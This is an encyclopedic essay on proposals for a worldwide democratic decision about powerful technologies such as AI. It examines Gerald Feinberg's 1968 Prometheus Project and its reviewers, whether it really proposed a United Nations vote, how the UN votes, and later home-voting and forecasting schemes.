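# Proposals for a worldwide democratic decision on powerful technologies, from Feinberg's Prometheus Project to the governance of AI

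## Who decides how a powerful technology is used

Since the 1960s, some scientists, philosophers and officials have proposed that humanity as a whole, not only the people who build a powerful technology, should decide what becomes of it. The American physicist Gerald Feinberg made an early proposal of this kind in his 1968 book *The Prometheus Project*. People now often retell it as a plan for a United Nations vote on artificial intelligence (AI). The proposals concern transformative technologies, which could change how most people live, or what human beings are, in ways that are hard to reverse. The usual examples are AI and human genetic engineering.

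All of these proposals respond to a mismatch between the people a technology affects and the people who decide how it is used. A laboratory in one country may release a system that changes work or warfare everywhere, under that country's laws or under no particular law. In a television interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported his answer as "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies deciding, but the remedy he named was regulation, which a single government can introduce without consulting anyone abroad. In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres (2026) said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" or by a few billionaires. *UN AI Vote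 Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no representation in seven major initiatives on governing AI.

Amodei and Guterres were making different complaints, and addressing one would not necessarily address the other. A vote among governments would give those 118 states a say, but it would do little for citizens whose own governments ignore them, and it would affect the companies only through the states that regulate them.

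Sometimes nobody decides how a technology is used. In *Technology and Morals*, the sociologist Ida Hoos (1968) used the car as an example. She noted that Americans had registered some 73 million cars by 1966, that motor vehicles produced 86 million of the country's 142 million tons of air pollution a year, and that the car had changed homes, leisure and the landscape. These effects came from many separate purchases and designs, and nobody chose the overall result. Hoos wanted "conscious and intelligent trade-offs" between present and future benefits and drawbacks, but doubted whether people sincerely wished to make them. A worldwide decision about such a technology would have to create a choice that had not existed before.

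### What the decision could be about

The broadest question concerns long-range goals, by which Feinberg meant desired future states that would take many generations of effort to reach. People easily agree on such goals, but their agreement settles little. In *The need for long-range goals*, a sceptical 1969 review, Branscomb remarked that nearly every American of his day would vote to eliminate ignorance and poverty, and that the country had the wealth and knowledge to do it, but that the hard part was carrying out the policy.

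A narrower question is which uses of a technology to permit. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, or that puts people's rights in undue danger. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first on regulating the field. This kind of decision covers how a technology is used, not whether it should exist. Somebody must then judge which systems meet the standard, and reassess them when they change.

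The remaining question is whether to build a technology at all. Austrians faced a similar question in November 1978, when they voted on whether to start up the country's first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf. A narrow majority voted no, and the station never ran. The refusal worked because a power station stays where it is. If most of the world declined to build a piece of software, a single country that went ahead could still export the results to everyone else, so a decision not to build it needs either near-universal agreement or some means of enforcement. The decision also has to come early, since a published method is hard to withdraw.

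Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. People may share the goal of longer, healthier lives but disagree bitterly about altering embryos. They may welcome AI in hospitals but oppose training ever more capable systems. A proposal that the world should "vote on AI" is therefore vague unless it specifies what people would vote on.

### Ways of asking the world's people

The Austrian referendum was a direct vote, in which individuals vote on the question themselves. A worldwide direct vote is possible in principle, but the world has no common electoral roll and no authority that could compile one, and somebody would have to settle the wording beforehand.

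Governments can also vote on their peoples' behalf. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution on AI governance that Russia had introduced. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's own press release, gives 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. Diplomats cast these votes as their governments instruct. Ordinary people take part only by having helped to choose their government, and in some countries they have not done even that. North Korea and Belarus were among the draft's co-authors, and their votes counted as much as those of the democracies on the other side.

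A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lot to resemble a population, who study a question, discuss it and give a judgement. In 2016 Ireland convened one, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair, to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion and other subjects. The members heard from experts and advocates over several weekends and recommended changing the ban. A parliamentary committee considered their report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

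Each method is weak on its own, but they can be combined, and the Irish case used all of them in turn. A direct vote includes everyone but cannot require them to read the papers first. Members of an assembly do read the papers, but they exclude nearly everyone else and depend on others to act on their conclusions. Governments have the staff to study a question and the power to carry out the answer, but each casts a single vote for a population that may be evenly divided.

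### How the United Nations decides

Most retellings of the idea refer the decision to the United Nations. The two relevant bodies are the General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, and the Security Council, which has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats on the Council, and the Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

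Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. It can make binding decisions only on the organisation's own affairs, where it approves the budget, sets what each member pays and creates subsidiary bodies. It can only advise on other matters, including how a state or a company uses a technology. The Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is handling unless the Council asks.

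Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same voting power as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Some reformers would weight votes by population instead. Decisions on "important questions" need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Under the Charter, these questions include recommendations on international peace and security, the election of Council members, the admission and expulsion of states, and the budget. Other decisions need only a simple majority, including decisions to add new categories to the two-thirds list.

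The AI vote of November 2026 shows how this classification can decide whether a draft passes. States that abstain do not count as voting, so 136 states voted, and the 79 in favour made up 58 per cent of them. This was enough for a simple majority, but the draft would have failed under the two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 votes. The 79 states were 41 per cent of the whole membership. CNews reports that the draft excluded military uses, which kept it at some distance from the peace-and-security category. The vote took place in committee, and the full Assembly votes afterwards on the texts its committees send up, often in bulk. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* describes one sitting in which the Assembly adopted 20 resolutions from a single committee by recorded vote. Governments would be free to ignore a new Assembly resolution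 on AI, as they are the many others.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council needs nine votes to decide a procedural matter. Any other decision needs nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. All UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may order them to cut off trade and communications with an offender, and after that may use force.

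The Council has the formal power to order all countries to stop developing a technology that it judges a threat to peace, but the United States and China, where the leading developers of AI are based, can each veto such an order. When the Council discussed AI in September 2026, the American speaker rejected global governance of AI development outright, while the Chinese side called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews. As long as they disagree, the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules on AI.

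States that want binding rules without the Council can write a treaty, but it binds only the states that join it, usually by signing the text and then ratifying it under their own constitutional procedures. Voting for an Assembly resolution creates no such legal duty, though the Assembly can endorse a treaty's text and invite states to sign it. Nearly every state has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. A worldwide decision through these channels would therefore have to be either a resolution, which the Assembly can address to every state without obliging any of them, or a treaty, which the most important states may decline to join.

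### The setting of 1968

That treaty opened for signature in the year Feinberg's book appeared, and nuclear weapons had done more than anything else to make people think of humanity as a single party with a single fate. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close military ties, surveyed experts about the next fifty years. According to *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), the median member of the panel on war gave a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and 25 per cent within twenty-five. Most of the panel expected such a war to grow out of a political crisis or a smaller conflict rather than a surprise attack. Ambitious proposals for international institutions were respectable at the time, and the panellists' 42 remedies included a UN police force not subject to the veto and a United Nations strong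 enough to lead to world government.

Computing and biology seemed to be moving just as fast. The same survey's automation panel forecast a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. It expected "legislating through automated plebiscite", in effect a direct vote by computer, slightly later. About a third of the panel expected automation to bring social upheaval. *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a public letter from a group of American intellectuals and activists called the Ad Hoc Committee, had gone further and predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the country did not change its policies. In biology, researchers had described the structure of DNA in 1953 and worked out the genetic code by the mid-1960s. RAND's science panel saw an even chance that, by about 2000, doctors would be able to correct some hereditary defects by altering genes. Hoos wrote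 in November 1968 that molecular biology had already made selective genetics "a distinct possibility", and cited it, along with the atom bomb, as a reason to ask whether people could control technology at all.

A new field, futures studies, had grown up around such questions. *The Future of the World* (Andersson, 2018) dates its high point to 1964–1973 and describes two quarrelling camps. One, whose outlook came from missile engineering and space research, treated the long term as something to forecast and manage. The other, which included the journalist Robert Jungk and the urban theorist Lewis Mumford, treated the future as a moral matter and feared that the forecasters would limit its possibilities. The RAND survey belonged to the first camp. It used a method named Delphi. The experts, kept separate from one another, answered four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart and were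 shown the group's answers each time so that they could reconsider. Other work fell between the camps. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of American scholars, said it wished less to predict than to suggest "alternative futures" among which people could choose.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts for their forecast and heard from 82. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, another seven were RAND consultants, and six of the rest were Europeans. Selecting people this way may be defensible for a forecast, since the point is to find those who know most. It is much harder to defend as a way of selecting who decides where humanity should go, and the futurists of the 1960s did not always keep the two tasks separate.

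Feinberg, writing in 1968, had artificial intelligence, genetic manipulation and much longer lives in mind. Today's retellings use the terms AGI and nanotechnology, which were not yet in use then. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, and AI researchers took it up in the early 2000s. Nanotechnology means building and manipulating matter at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974, and the American engineer Eric Drexler made it famous in 1986.

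## What Gerald Feinberg proposed in 1968, and whether it was a United Nations vote

Gerald Feinberg (1933–1992) was a theoretical physicist at Columbia University, where he once chaired the physics department. Physicists remember him for predicting the muon neutrino, a subatomic particle that experimenters detected in 1962, and for naming the tachyon, a hypothetical particle that would travel faster than light. He also wrote about how science might change human life. In 1966 he argued in *Physics Today* for cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that later medicine can revive them. His 215-page book on humanity's goals, *The Prometheus Project*, came out soon afterwards. A library catalogue lists its publication year as 1968 and its copyright year as 1969, so writers cite it under both.

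This account relies on reviewers who quoted the book and on Feinberg's own later words, not on the book's full text. Lewis Branscomb wrote the most detailed review, for *Physics Today* in November 1969. He was a physicist who had just become head of the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory. He disliked the proposal but quoted Feinberg often, so readers can usually tell Feinberg's words from Branscomb's, which matters a good deal for the question of the vote.

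### Why the choice had to come before the technologies

A long-range goal in Feinberg's sense takes many generations to reach. Branscomb pointed out that it therefore needs a reasonable chance of still seeming valid to the people who inherit the work. Ending death from old age might qualify as such a goal, but wiping out one disease in ten years would not.

Feinberg argued for choosing such goals at once. For many centuries, he reasoned, people had altered their surroundings and their own heredity only slightly. Then technology had, rather suddenly, made all societies depend on one another, and it might soon allow irreversible changes to human beings themselves. If nobody chose new goals first, people would use this power to pursue the goals they already had. Feinberg feared that within a few decades its users would have changed so much that they could no longer look at unaltered human life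 with detachment.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. Suppose doctors removed the fear of death from a whole generation. If people were later asked whether the change had been good, everyone would answer with the new feelings, so their approval would be weak evidence. Trial and error works when the people judging a trial have changed little since it began. The philosopher Karl Popper's case for piecemeal reform rests on the same assumption. Feinberg thought some technologies would change people too much for this to work, so people had to judge those technologies before using them.

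It is less clear why the people of 1968 should be trusted to judge. Branscomb remarked that Feinberg was implicitly crediting humanity's "present primitive state" with objectivity. Feinberg himself gave a reason to doubt this, in a passage that the novelist Joanna Russ quoted in her review for The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction (1969). He wrote that every society conditions its members into certain beliefs and habits, mostly without noticing, which would also apply to the people of 1968.

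A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. Unaltered people can still choose whether to change, and the change may be irreversible. This is a reason to decide before acting, and to act slowly, even if the people deciding are not especially wise. But it does not support the stronger claim that Branscomb found in the book, that people could now work out an "objective ethical and moral structure" for dealing with artificial intelligence, genetic manipulation and much longer lives.

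Feinberg also had to show that 1968 was not too early to choose goals. He wrote that science had advanced far enough for people to be confident that ignorance of the natural world would not seriously spoil their choice. Branscomb replied that he believed both this claim and Feinberg's claim about the unique moment were false, but he did not say why.

Feinberg's claim about knowledge is plausible for some goals. People can decide whether they want to live to 200 without knowing which genes control ageing. The claim is much weaker for goals whose side effects depend on how the planet works. Feinberg was counting on the worldwide spread of the parts of Western culture that produce high living standards, at a time when scientists had only begun to warn that burning coal and oil would warm the climate. People voting for that goal in 1970 would not have known about one of its largest harms.

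Feinberg's own goal was for humanity to transform itself into something very different. On page 50 he wrote that the conscious mind despairs when it recognises "its own finitude", and that people therefore cannot find lasting contentment in anything like their present form. He added that he did not know how far others would agree.

This argument has a gap, because a mind that lived for ten thousand years would still be finite and might despair just as much. Feinberg could reply that he meant a change in the mind and not only in its lifespan, but then he would need to say which change would end the despair. But the case for a collective choice does not depend on his answer. He presented his support for the transformation as his own opinion, and someone who found it repellent could still want humanity to decide on it together.

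### An agency, a convention and hundreds of millions of people

Feinberg proposed a body called the Prometheus Coordinating Agency to get the effort going. He hoped that somebody would call an international convention within about two years to start the project, which he did not expect to finish quickly. Branscomb quotes him as saying that the work of setting goals would involve "perhaps hundreds of millions of people" and "a sizable portion of the human race".

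The world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969, so 300 million participants would have been roughly one person in twelve. Feinberg was describing a mass movement that people would presumably join if it interested them, and volunteers tend to differ from people who don't join. Even if all 300 million agreed on a goal, it would still be unclear what entitled them to choose for everyone else.

Feinberg did not want to depend on governments, and he thought it at least impractical to depend only on scientists and other intellectuals. He explained both views more fully two decades later in *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions* (Shafer, 1990), an interview for the newsletter of the Foresight Institute. Eric Drexler had co-founded this American non-profit in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology, and Feinberg sat on its advisory board.

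When asked whether government should play some role, Feinberg objected that the question "assumes we already know what we want to do as a species". He said governments might eventually help to carry out policies but had no place in "the larger planning arena". He saw government as a means of reaching aims, and humanity had not yet agreed on any.

He distrusted scientists, himself included, for a different reason. He said they mean to benefit science, and what is best for science may or may not be best for the public. He wanted organised religion to take part "as a matter of strategy", along with any group that feels it has a stake in the outcome. This test is generous because it lets each group decide whether the matter concerns it. He did not explain what should happen if a participating church and laboratory wanted opposite things.

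A vote could settle such a disagreement, and Branscomb wrote of "a kind of global town meeting" and of humanity's future being determined by "the votes of Feinberg's Prometheans". In a New England town meeting, residents debate the town's business and then vote on it. Both phrases are Branscomb's own. The physicist Stephen Hsu, in a blog post called *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021), summarised the book's last chapter as proposing "a global democratic process" for setting long-term goals, which also implies some kind of popular decision. Neither Branscomb nor Hsu mentioned a ballot paper, a voting threshold or a rule for breaking deadlock.

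When Feinberg spoke for himself in 1990, he talked of public debate, "general agreement" and "consensus". Under majority rule, 51 per cent of voters could commit everyone's descendants to altered genes. If the project required consensus, a fairly small group of objectors could prevent it, and the unaltered human being would remain the default. Feinberg worried mainly about irreversible change, which is a good reason to prefer consensus, but a consensus might never form on the transformation he favoured on page 50.

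Feinberg told Shafer that if he discovered a way to control ageing in the meantime, he would want a consensus on the underlying issues before going ahead. He would be inclined not to publish until he had a better sense of what people should do with the discovery, since nobody, he said, can prevent others from using an idea once it is known. He called this a "purely personal" view and declined to urge it on other scientists.

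Silence of this sort gains time only if nobody else makes the discovery. Hsu's post includes an example from Feinberg's own work. Hsu and a colleague, Pierre Sikivie, worked out a force that arises when particles exchange pairs of neutrinos, and learned only afterwards that Feinberg and Joseph Sucher had already studied it. If two groups of physicists can find an obscure force independently, a treatment for ageing, which many more people are looking for, would be unlikely to stay hidden for long.

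Feinberg's worry about the danger of publishing has held up better. Biologists described the gene-editing method CRISPR in 2012. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used it on human embryos and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the births. Feinberg wanted society to settle the fundamental questions beforehand, so that individual scientists would not face them alone.

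That did not happen in his lifetime. Feinberg published a four-page article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy* in 1971, also titled "The Prometheus Project", according to an online philosophy archive's entry for *The Prometheus Project* (1968). In 1990 he was still urging the Foresight Institute to begin "the broadest possible public debate" and telling Shafer that "we've already lost more time than we can afford". He thought it might already be getting too late for some technologies.

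### What the reviewers objected to

Branscomb expected many readers to give up at page 23, where Feinberg admitted that people find it hard to care about distant goals while others are starving and the survival of humanity is in doubt. Feinberg answered that technology and the spread of Western culture would solve most immediate problems in a relatively short time. He called the population crisis "relatively short term", because some form of birth control would probably end it.

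He was partly right. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1 per cent, and birth control had much to do with the slowdown. But the population has still grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and more than 600 million people still go hungry. Birth control also does nothing to prevent nuclear war, the most likely reason in 1968 for doubting that humanity would survive.

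Feinberg had a better answer available, which was that people can work on urgent and distant problems at the same time, particularly if the chance to deal with the distant ones is about to pass. That doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because hungry people have less time than others to discuss the distant future and would be the least represented in a project that relied on volunteers.

Branscomb's political objection was that Feinberg misunderstood how people act collectively. He mockingly suggested judging the prospects for a worldwide movement by the success of Moral Re-Armament in the Soviet Union and China. Moral Re-Armament was a strongly anti-communist international movement for spiritual renewal, and neither state would have let it organise. Nor would they have let an independent agency ask their citizens where humanity should go.

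The Soviet Union and China had more than a quarter of the world's people. Feinberg could have found his hundreds of millions in India, Western Europe and the Americas, but a project without the two countries could not have claimed to speak for humanity. It would also have had no control over research in two large states that already had nuclear weapons. His later advice to work through organised religion partly addresses the problem, because churches and mosques reach people whom a new agency would not, but the Soviet and Chinese states restricted religion too.

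Any scheme that goes around governments has the serious problem that it can reach only the people whom governments leave alone. Relying on governments, however, would let them control what their people hear and how they may answer. Feinberg seems to have accepted the narrower reach in order to keep the project independent.

Branscomb also complained that Feinberg had paid relatively little attention to carrying out the goals, which Branscomb considered the harder part. He added, perhaps not quite seriously, that a religious prophet might do better than the Prometheus Coordinating Agency. Prophets work by changing what people want. Feinberg had considered something similar, and Russ attacked that part of the book.

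In the passage she quoted from page 166, Feinberg accepted that reaching a goal might involve the "psychological conditioning of future generations". He argued that all societies already condition their children, so doing it consciously would introduce no new moral principle. People would still have to decide which principles to instil, and he thought "the freely chosen goals of the human race" were worthy candidates.

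Russ wrote that Feinberg's attempt to keep moral considerations out of his discussion had exposed him to "the oldest and most vicious of ethical fallacies". She did not name the fallacy in that sentence, but the passage has a clear flaw. That societies already shape children without a plan does not show that a planned programme would be equally acceptable. Ordinary upbringing comes from parents, teachers, friends and books that contradict one another, and a child can play one off against another. To work, a programme designed to make a particular goal last for centuries would have to remove much of that freedom.

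The passage is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Feinberg's argument. He wanted people to choose early because altered human beings could not judge their alteration with detachment, but children conditioned to accept a goal would have the same trouble judging the goal. Only the generation that voted would have chosen freely, and later generations would carry out its instructions. A project lasting many generations does need successors who want to continue it, so Feinberg had to explain where they would come from. He could have relied on persuasion and accepted that a later generation might vote to stop.

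Branscomb's remaining complaint was that Feinberg was inconsistent about human reason. Feinberg's last page described the search for goals as an expression of his "ultimate belief in the existence and power of human rationality", but on page 50 he had found human beings so unsatisfactory that they needed remaking. The clash is smaller than Branscomb supposed, because Feinberg's complaint on page 50 was that people are finite and know it. Someone can regret that people die and still trust their reasoning.

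Branscomb's doubt about himself is a stronger objection. He answered Feinberg's appeal for agreement with "Not one bit", and wrote that he would not trust himself "or any other mortal" to take on a "Frankensteinian project". This doubt applies to a worldwide electorate as much as to a committee of experts. But it counts equally against making no joint decision, because laboratories, firms and armies will then make the choice piece by piece, with the same limited reason and less discussion.

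Branscomb wanted to replace the project with a single long-range goal of keeping humanity's options open and preserving "variety in the gene pool". He meant this as a rebuke, but it is close to the modest version of Feinberg's own argument, that people should avoid irreversible steps they have not thought about. Feinberg, however, hoped that humanity would think the matter over and then perhaps transform itself, while Branscomb wanted it to refrain from transforming itself.

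Russ was harsher. She called the book "stupid beyond description" and said that science fiction had explored its topics for years. She wrote that nobody was equal to the question of whether mankind ought to have conscious long-range goals, and faulted Feinberg for failing to notice how hard it was. Another novelist, Farmer (1970), reviewed the book in *The Prometheus Project* for *Science Fiction Review*, and Hsu lists further reviews in *Science* and *H+ Magazine*.

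### How the United Nations came into the story

Branscomb, Russ and Hsu did not mention the United Nations when they described the book, and Feinberg did not mention it to Shafer. Ben Goertzel does mention the United Nations in his recollections. Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI and founded SingularityNET, a company that aims to develop AI on a decentralised network. He read the book as a child in the 1970s and has credited it with turning him towards his career.

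Goertzel gave one version in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel* (2020). He said Feinberg had predicted superhuman thinking machines, molecular nanotechnology and human immortality within a few decades, and had then proposed a UN survey. The UN would send people to "every little village" in the remotest parts of Africa and South America to explain what was coming. Everyone on the planet would then vote on whether to use the technologies for expanded consciousness or for "rampant consumerism".

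Goertzel told the story differently in a later interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The technologies and the two options were much the same, but he didn't mention envoys. He said the UN was to "roll out digital computers all around the world" so that people could vote on what purpose the technology should serve. The two versions are compatible, since one plan could include both envoys and computers, but the differences suggest that Goertzel remembered the general idea and filled in the details as he spoke.

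| | Branscomb, on the 1968 book | Feinberg to Shafer, 1990 | Goertzel on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2020 | Goertzel to Shapira, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Perhaps hundreds of millions of people | Any group that feels it has a stake | Everyone on the planet | People all around the world |
| Who organises it | The Prometheus Coordinating Agency, without relying on governments | No single body; governments may help with implementation, not planning | The UN | The UN |
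| How they decide | A "global town meeting" with votes | Public debate and general agreement | Envoys explain the choice, then people vote | People vote by computer |
| What they decide | Humanity's long-range goals | What human life should be like, and which technologies to foster or avoid | Expanded consciousness or consumerism | Expanded consciousness or consumerism |

Parts of Goertzel's account have independent support. Branscomb confirms that the book dealt with artificial intelligence and much longer lives, and that much of humanity was to take part in the decision. Russ lists "the extension of consciousness" and "virtual immortality" among its topics. So Goertzel did not invent the hope of a larger kind of mind, and that hope also fits the transformation Feinberg wanted.

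Goertzel also got other details wrong. In both interviews he called Feinberg a Princeton physicist, but Feinberg was at Columbia. The mistake may come from the year Feinberg spent at the Institute for Advanced Study, which is in the town of Princeton but separate from the university. In 2020 Goertzel also thought Feinberg had died in the mid-1980s, but Feinberg lived until 1992. Goertzel told Shapira that he had found the book in a used bookshop in Haddonfield, New Jersey, but has said elsewhere that it was in the town library. He was about seven when he first read it, and such errors are unsurprising after almost half a century, but his memory is a poor source for the finer points of the plan.

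A role for the UN fits badly with what Branscomb reported. Feinberg rejected dependence on governments, and the UN depends on governments to fund it, instruct its delegates and decide whether its staff may enter their villages. Feinberg had also proposed his own agency, which he would hardly have needed if the UN was to do the work. His answer to Shafer also counts against a UN role, since a body made up of governments could hardly do the planning if governments were to stay out of it.

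This does not rule out a smaller role for the UN. Feinberg might have suggested that it host the opening convention, lend its name, or help to reach people in poor countries, and a young reader might have remembered that as the UN running everything. The word "convention" could also have misled someone. In diplomacy it often means a treaty, of the kind states draw up through the UN, but it can also mean a large meeting, and Branscomb's phrase that a convention "could be called" suggests a meeting. The only way to know whether the book mentions the UN at all is to check its text.

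Voting by computer is equally unconfirmed, though the idea would have fit in 1968. RAND's automation panel had already expected automated plebiscites, and other writers proposed electronic voting schemes. Feinberg could well have included one, but Goertzel could just as easily have got the idea elsewhere. Goertzel said in 2020 that he saw his own efforts to "democratize technology" through SingularityNET foreshadowed in the book.

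The evidence on molecular machines is mixed. Feinberg told Shafer that in the early 1960s he had read about "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman discussed building things atom by atom, so he knew of the idea before he wrote his book. But he said he soon moved on to other interests and returned to the subject only around 1984, when he was writing a book on the future of science and came across a paper by Drexler. He later read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and joined the Foresight Institute's board. By 1990 he thought that the most interesting use of nanotechnology would be to produce "ultra-intelligent beings". A reader who knew of these later views could easily assume that he already held them in 1968.

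Goertzel's retelling also changes what people would decide. In both of his versions, the technologies are already coming and voters choose what to use them for. Feinberg told Shafer that the book mainly aimed to work out what human life should be like, and from that which technologies "we should foster and which we should wish to avoid", so humanity could reject a technology. He also left the list of goals open, whereas a ballot offering expanded consciousness or rampant consumerism would have made its author's preference obvious and left out Branscomb, who wanted neither.

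The phrase "United Nations vote" is even further from the book than Goertzel's description, which was of a direct vote by the world's people, organised by the UN. Readers will probably take the phrase to mean governments voting in the General Assembly. Nothing in Goertzel's recollections or in the reviews connects Feinberg with such a vote, and his insistence on keeping governments out of the planning is strong evidence that he would have opposed one.

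## Other written proposals for consulting the whole world

Feinberg did not work out how hundreds of millions of people would reach a decision. Other writers, before and after him, addressed parts of that problem. They proposed ways to collect votes from people at home, settle disputed facts before a vote, have governments review new technologies jointly, and decide humanity's future without a ballot. Several of them were writing about one country or public affairs in general, so their designs would need some adapting for a worldwide decision about a transformative technology.

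### Voting from home

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer famous for the geodesic dome, proposed electric voting in *No More Secondhand God*, which he wrote in verse in 1940 and published in 1963. Hoffman quotes the central passage in *Devise a mechanical means for nation-wide voting*. Every adult American would vote "daily and secretly". Fuller thought the engineering was simple, noting that Americans already held three times as many telephone conversations each day as the record number of votes cast in a presidential election. He also thought electric voting would give democracy the speed of decision that he considered a dictator's greatest strength.

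In 1962 Fuller predicted two-way television that would let viewers answer yes or no, a "constant referendum of democracy" (quoted in Hack Education, 2015). That year he also described the Geoscope, a giant globe on which computers would display data about the world's population and resources. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Geoscope Quotes* includes his hope that radio would relay these displays everywhere, so that all the world's people could consider all its problems together. He did not explain in these passages who would word the questions.

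The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Digitizing Democracy for the 21st Century* (2016) traces the use of technology for deliberative democracy back to Fuller's telephone proposal, but his scheme involved very little deliberation. A voter would take in the news and send back an answer, without having to hear from anyone who disagreed. Fuller told doubters that people should try direct democracy and could give it up contentedly if it failed. That is reasonable for taxes, which voters can quickly reverse, but it is a poor way to make the irreversible choices that worried Feinberg, because the majority behind a permanent decision might last only a day.

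Fuller also claimed that effective cheating would be mathematically impossible. Hoffman, who had worked with computers for over twenty years, agreed, but most election security specialists don't. In 2018 the American National Academies advised against returning marked ballots over the internet, because no known technology could guarantee that they would stay secret, secure and verifiable.

The American sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1972), in *Minerva*, objected to votes without discussion. He cited Hitler's Germany and Napoleonic France as evidence that putting a motion to the people "raw" helps demagogues. His team in New York was using money from the National Science Foundation to design an electronic town hall called MINERVA (Multiple Input Network for Evaluating Reactions, Votes and Attitudes). He did not expect the full system to be ready before 1985.

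A MINERVA session would take most of a day off work. At 10:30 a.m., a speaker or panel would introduce the question in a national broadcast. From 11 to 1, groups of up to 30 people would discuss it by conference call, using buttons to ask to speak, show approval or dissent, and vote. At 2, communities of 300 to 2,000 would meet over two-way cable television, starting with a report of how their small groups had voted. At the next level up, communities of 6,000 to 40,000 would listen to a radio or television discussion that members joined by telephone. The top level would link these communities across a state, a nation or a "group of nations", with experts and leaders in a studio responding to frequent counts of opinion.

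Each group would choose delegates to speak at the tier above, instead of sending people who already held office. Participants could follow the discussions higher up, and the organisers could return the final resolution to everyone to approve or reject. Etzioni did not give that vote legal force, and he wrote that the system's effect would depend partly on how responsive the government was.

His team tested the lowest tier with 29 conference calls of nine people each. Of the 261 participants, 67 per cent said they could easily get a turn to speak, 65 per cent thought the discussions were effective, and 73 per cent felt their vote reflected their position well. This is decent evidence that nine people can discuss a social problem by telephone. The calls did not test the delegates or the upper tiers, and the claim to serve millions of people depends on them.

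Etzioni also sketched a version that used only telephones. Groups of 30 would each send a representative to another group of 30. Five rounds would cover 24.3 million people, and six would cover about 729 million. Today's population of more than 8 billion would need a seventh round. The final call would have about a dozen participants, each representing some 700 million people.

Delegation on this scale can distort the result badly. If each representative votes as the majority of their group did, 16 people in a group of 30 control its vote, 16 such groups control the next one up, and so on. After five rounds, a faction with a little over 4 per cent of the participants could win at the top if its members were in the right groups. A final vote by everyone would guard against this, but participants could only accept or reject a text that the delegates had written.

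The result would also depend on how people were grouped. Etzioni expected people to insist on "natural" groups, such as neighbourhoods, and doubted that a system of random groups would survive once its political importance became clear. On a world scale, language alone would push people into national groups, and the upper tiers would start to resemble the United Nations with different delegates. Governments that monitor telephone calls could also monitor these discussions.

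The idea returned to American politics in 1992, when the businessman Ross Perot ran for president. Elon University's *Transforming Democracy* records that he promised regular electronic town meetings and wanted new federal taxes decided by national referendum instead of by Congress. Critics pictured silent voters, each alone in an "electronic cocoon". Etzioni's discussion groups address that criticism fairly well, but they do less to address the warning in Elon University's *The Shape of the Electronic Republic* that constant instant votes would paralyse representative government, since legislators could hardly defend an unpopular decision long enough to see whether it worked.

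### Settling the facts first

Etzioni wanted experts to supply information during the discussion, but experts often disagree, and voters are badly placed to tell which is right. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political theorist, worked on a version of this problem about the future. In 1960 he began a project called Futuribles, his word for the futures that might develop from the present. DeJouvenel (1965) argued in *Futuribles* that there could be no science of the future, but that there were rigorous ways of thinking about it. The project had published 83 essays by then.

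At a RAND seminar in 1964 he proposed a "surmising forum", where specialists from different fields would combine their forecasts into broader ones. He wanted it because, as Andersson recounts, he feared that a faction in power could easily present its own programme as what the times required, and that everyone else would struggle to answer. Rival forecasts would help them answer. He considered a public agency with constitutionally protected independence, but preferred a "free market for surmises" among private institutes.

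The forum would have had influence by choosing which futures people discussed, though it would not have made any decisions. Critics saw this influence as a form of elite rule. Robert Jungk, who attended a Futuribles conference in Paris in 1965, wrote mockingly of "a hundred wise men" trying to predict the future without a crystal ball. Andersson argues that de Jouvenel cared more about order than about public choice, and that he thought mass society was prone to irrationality.

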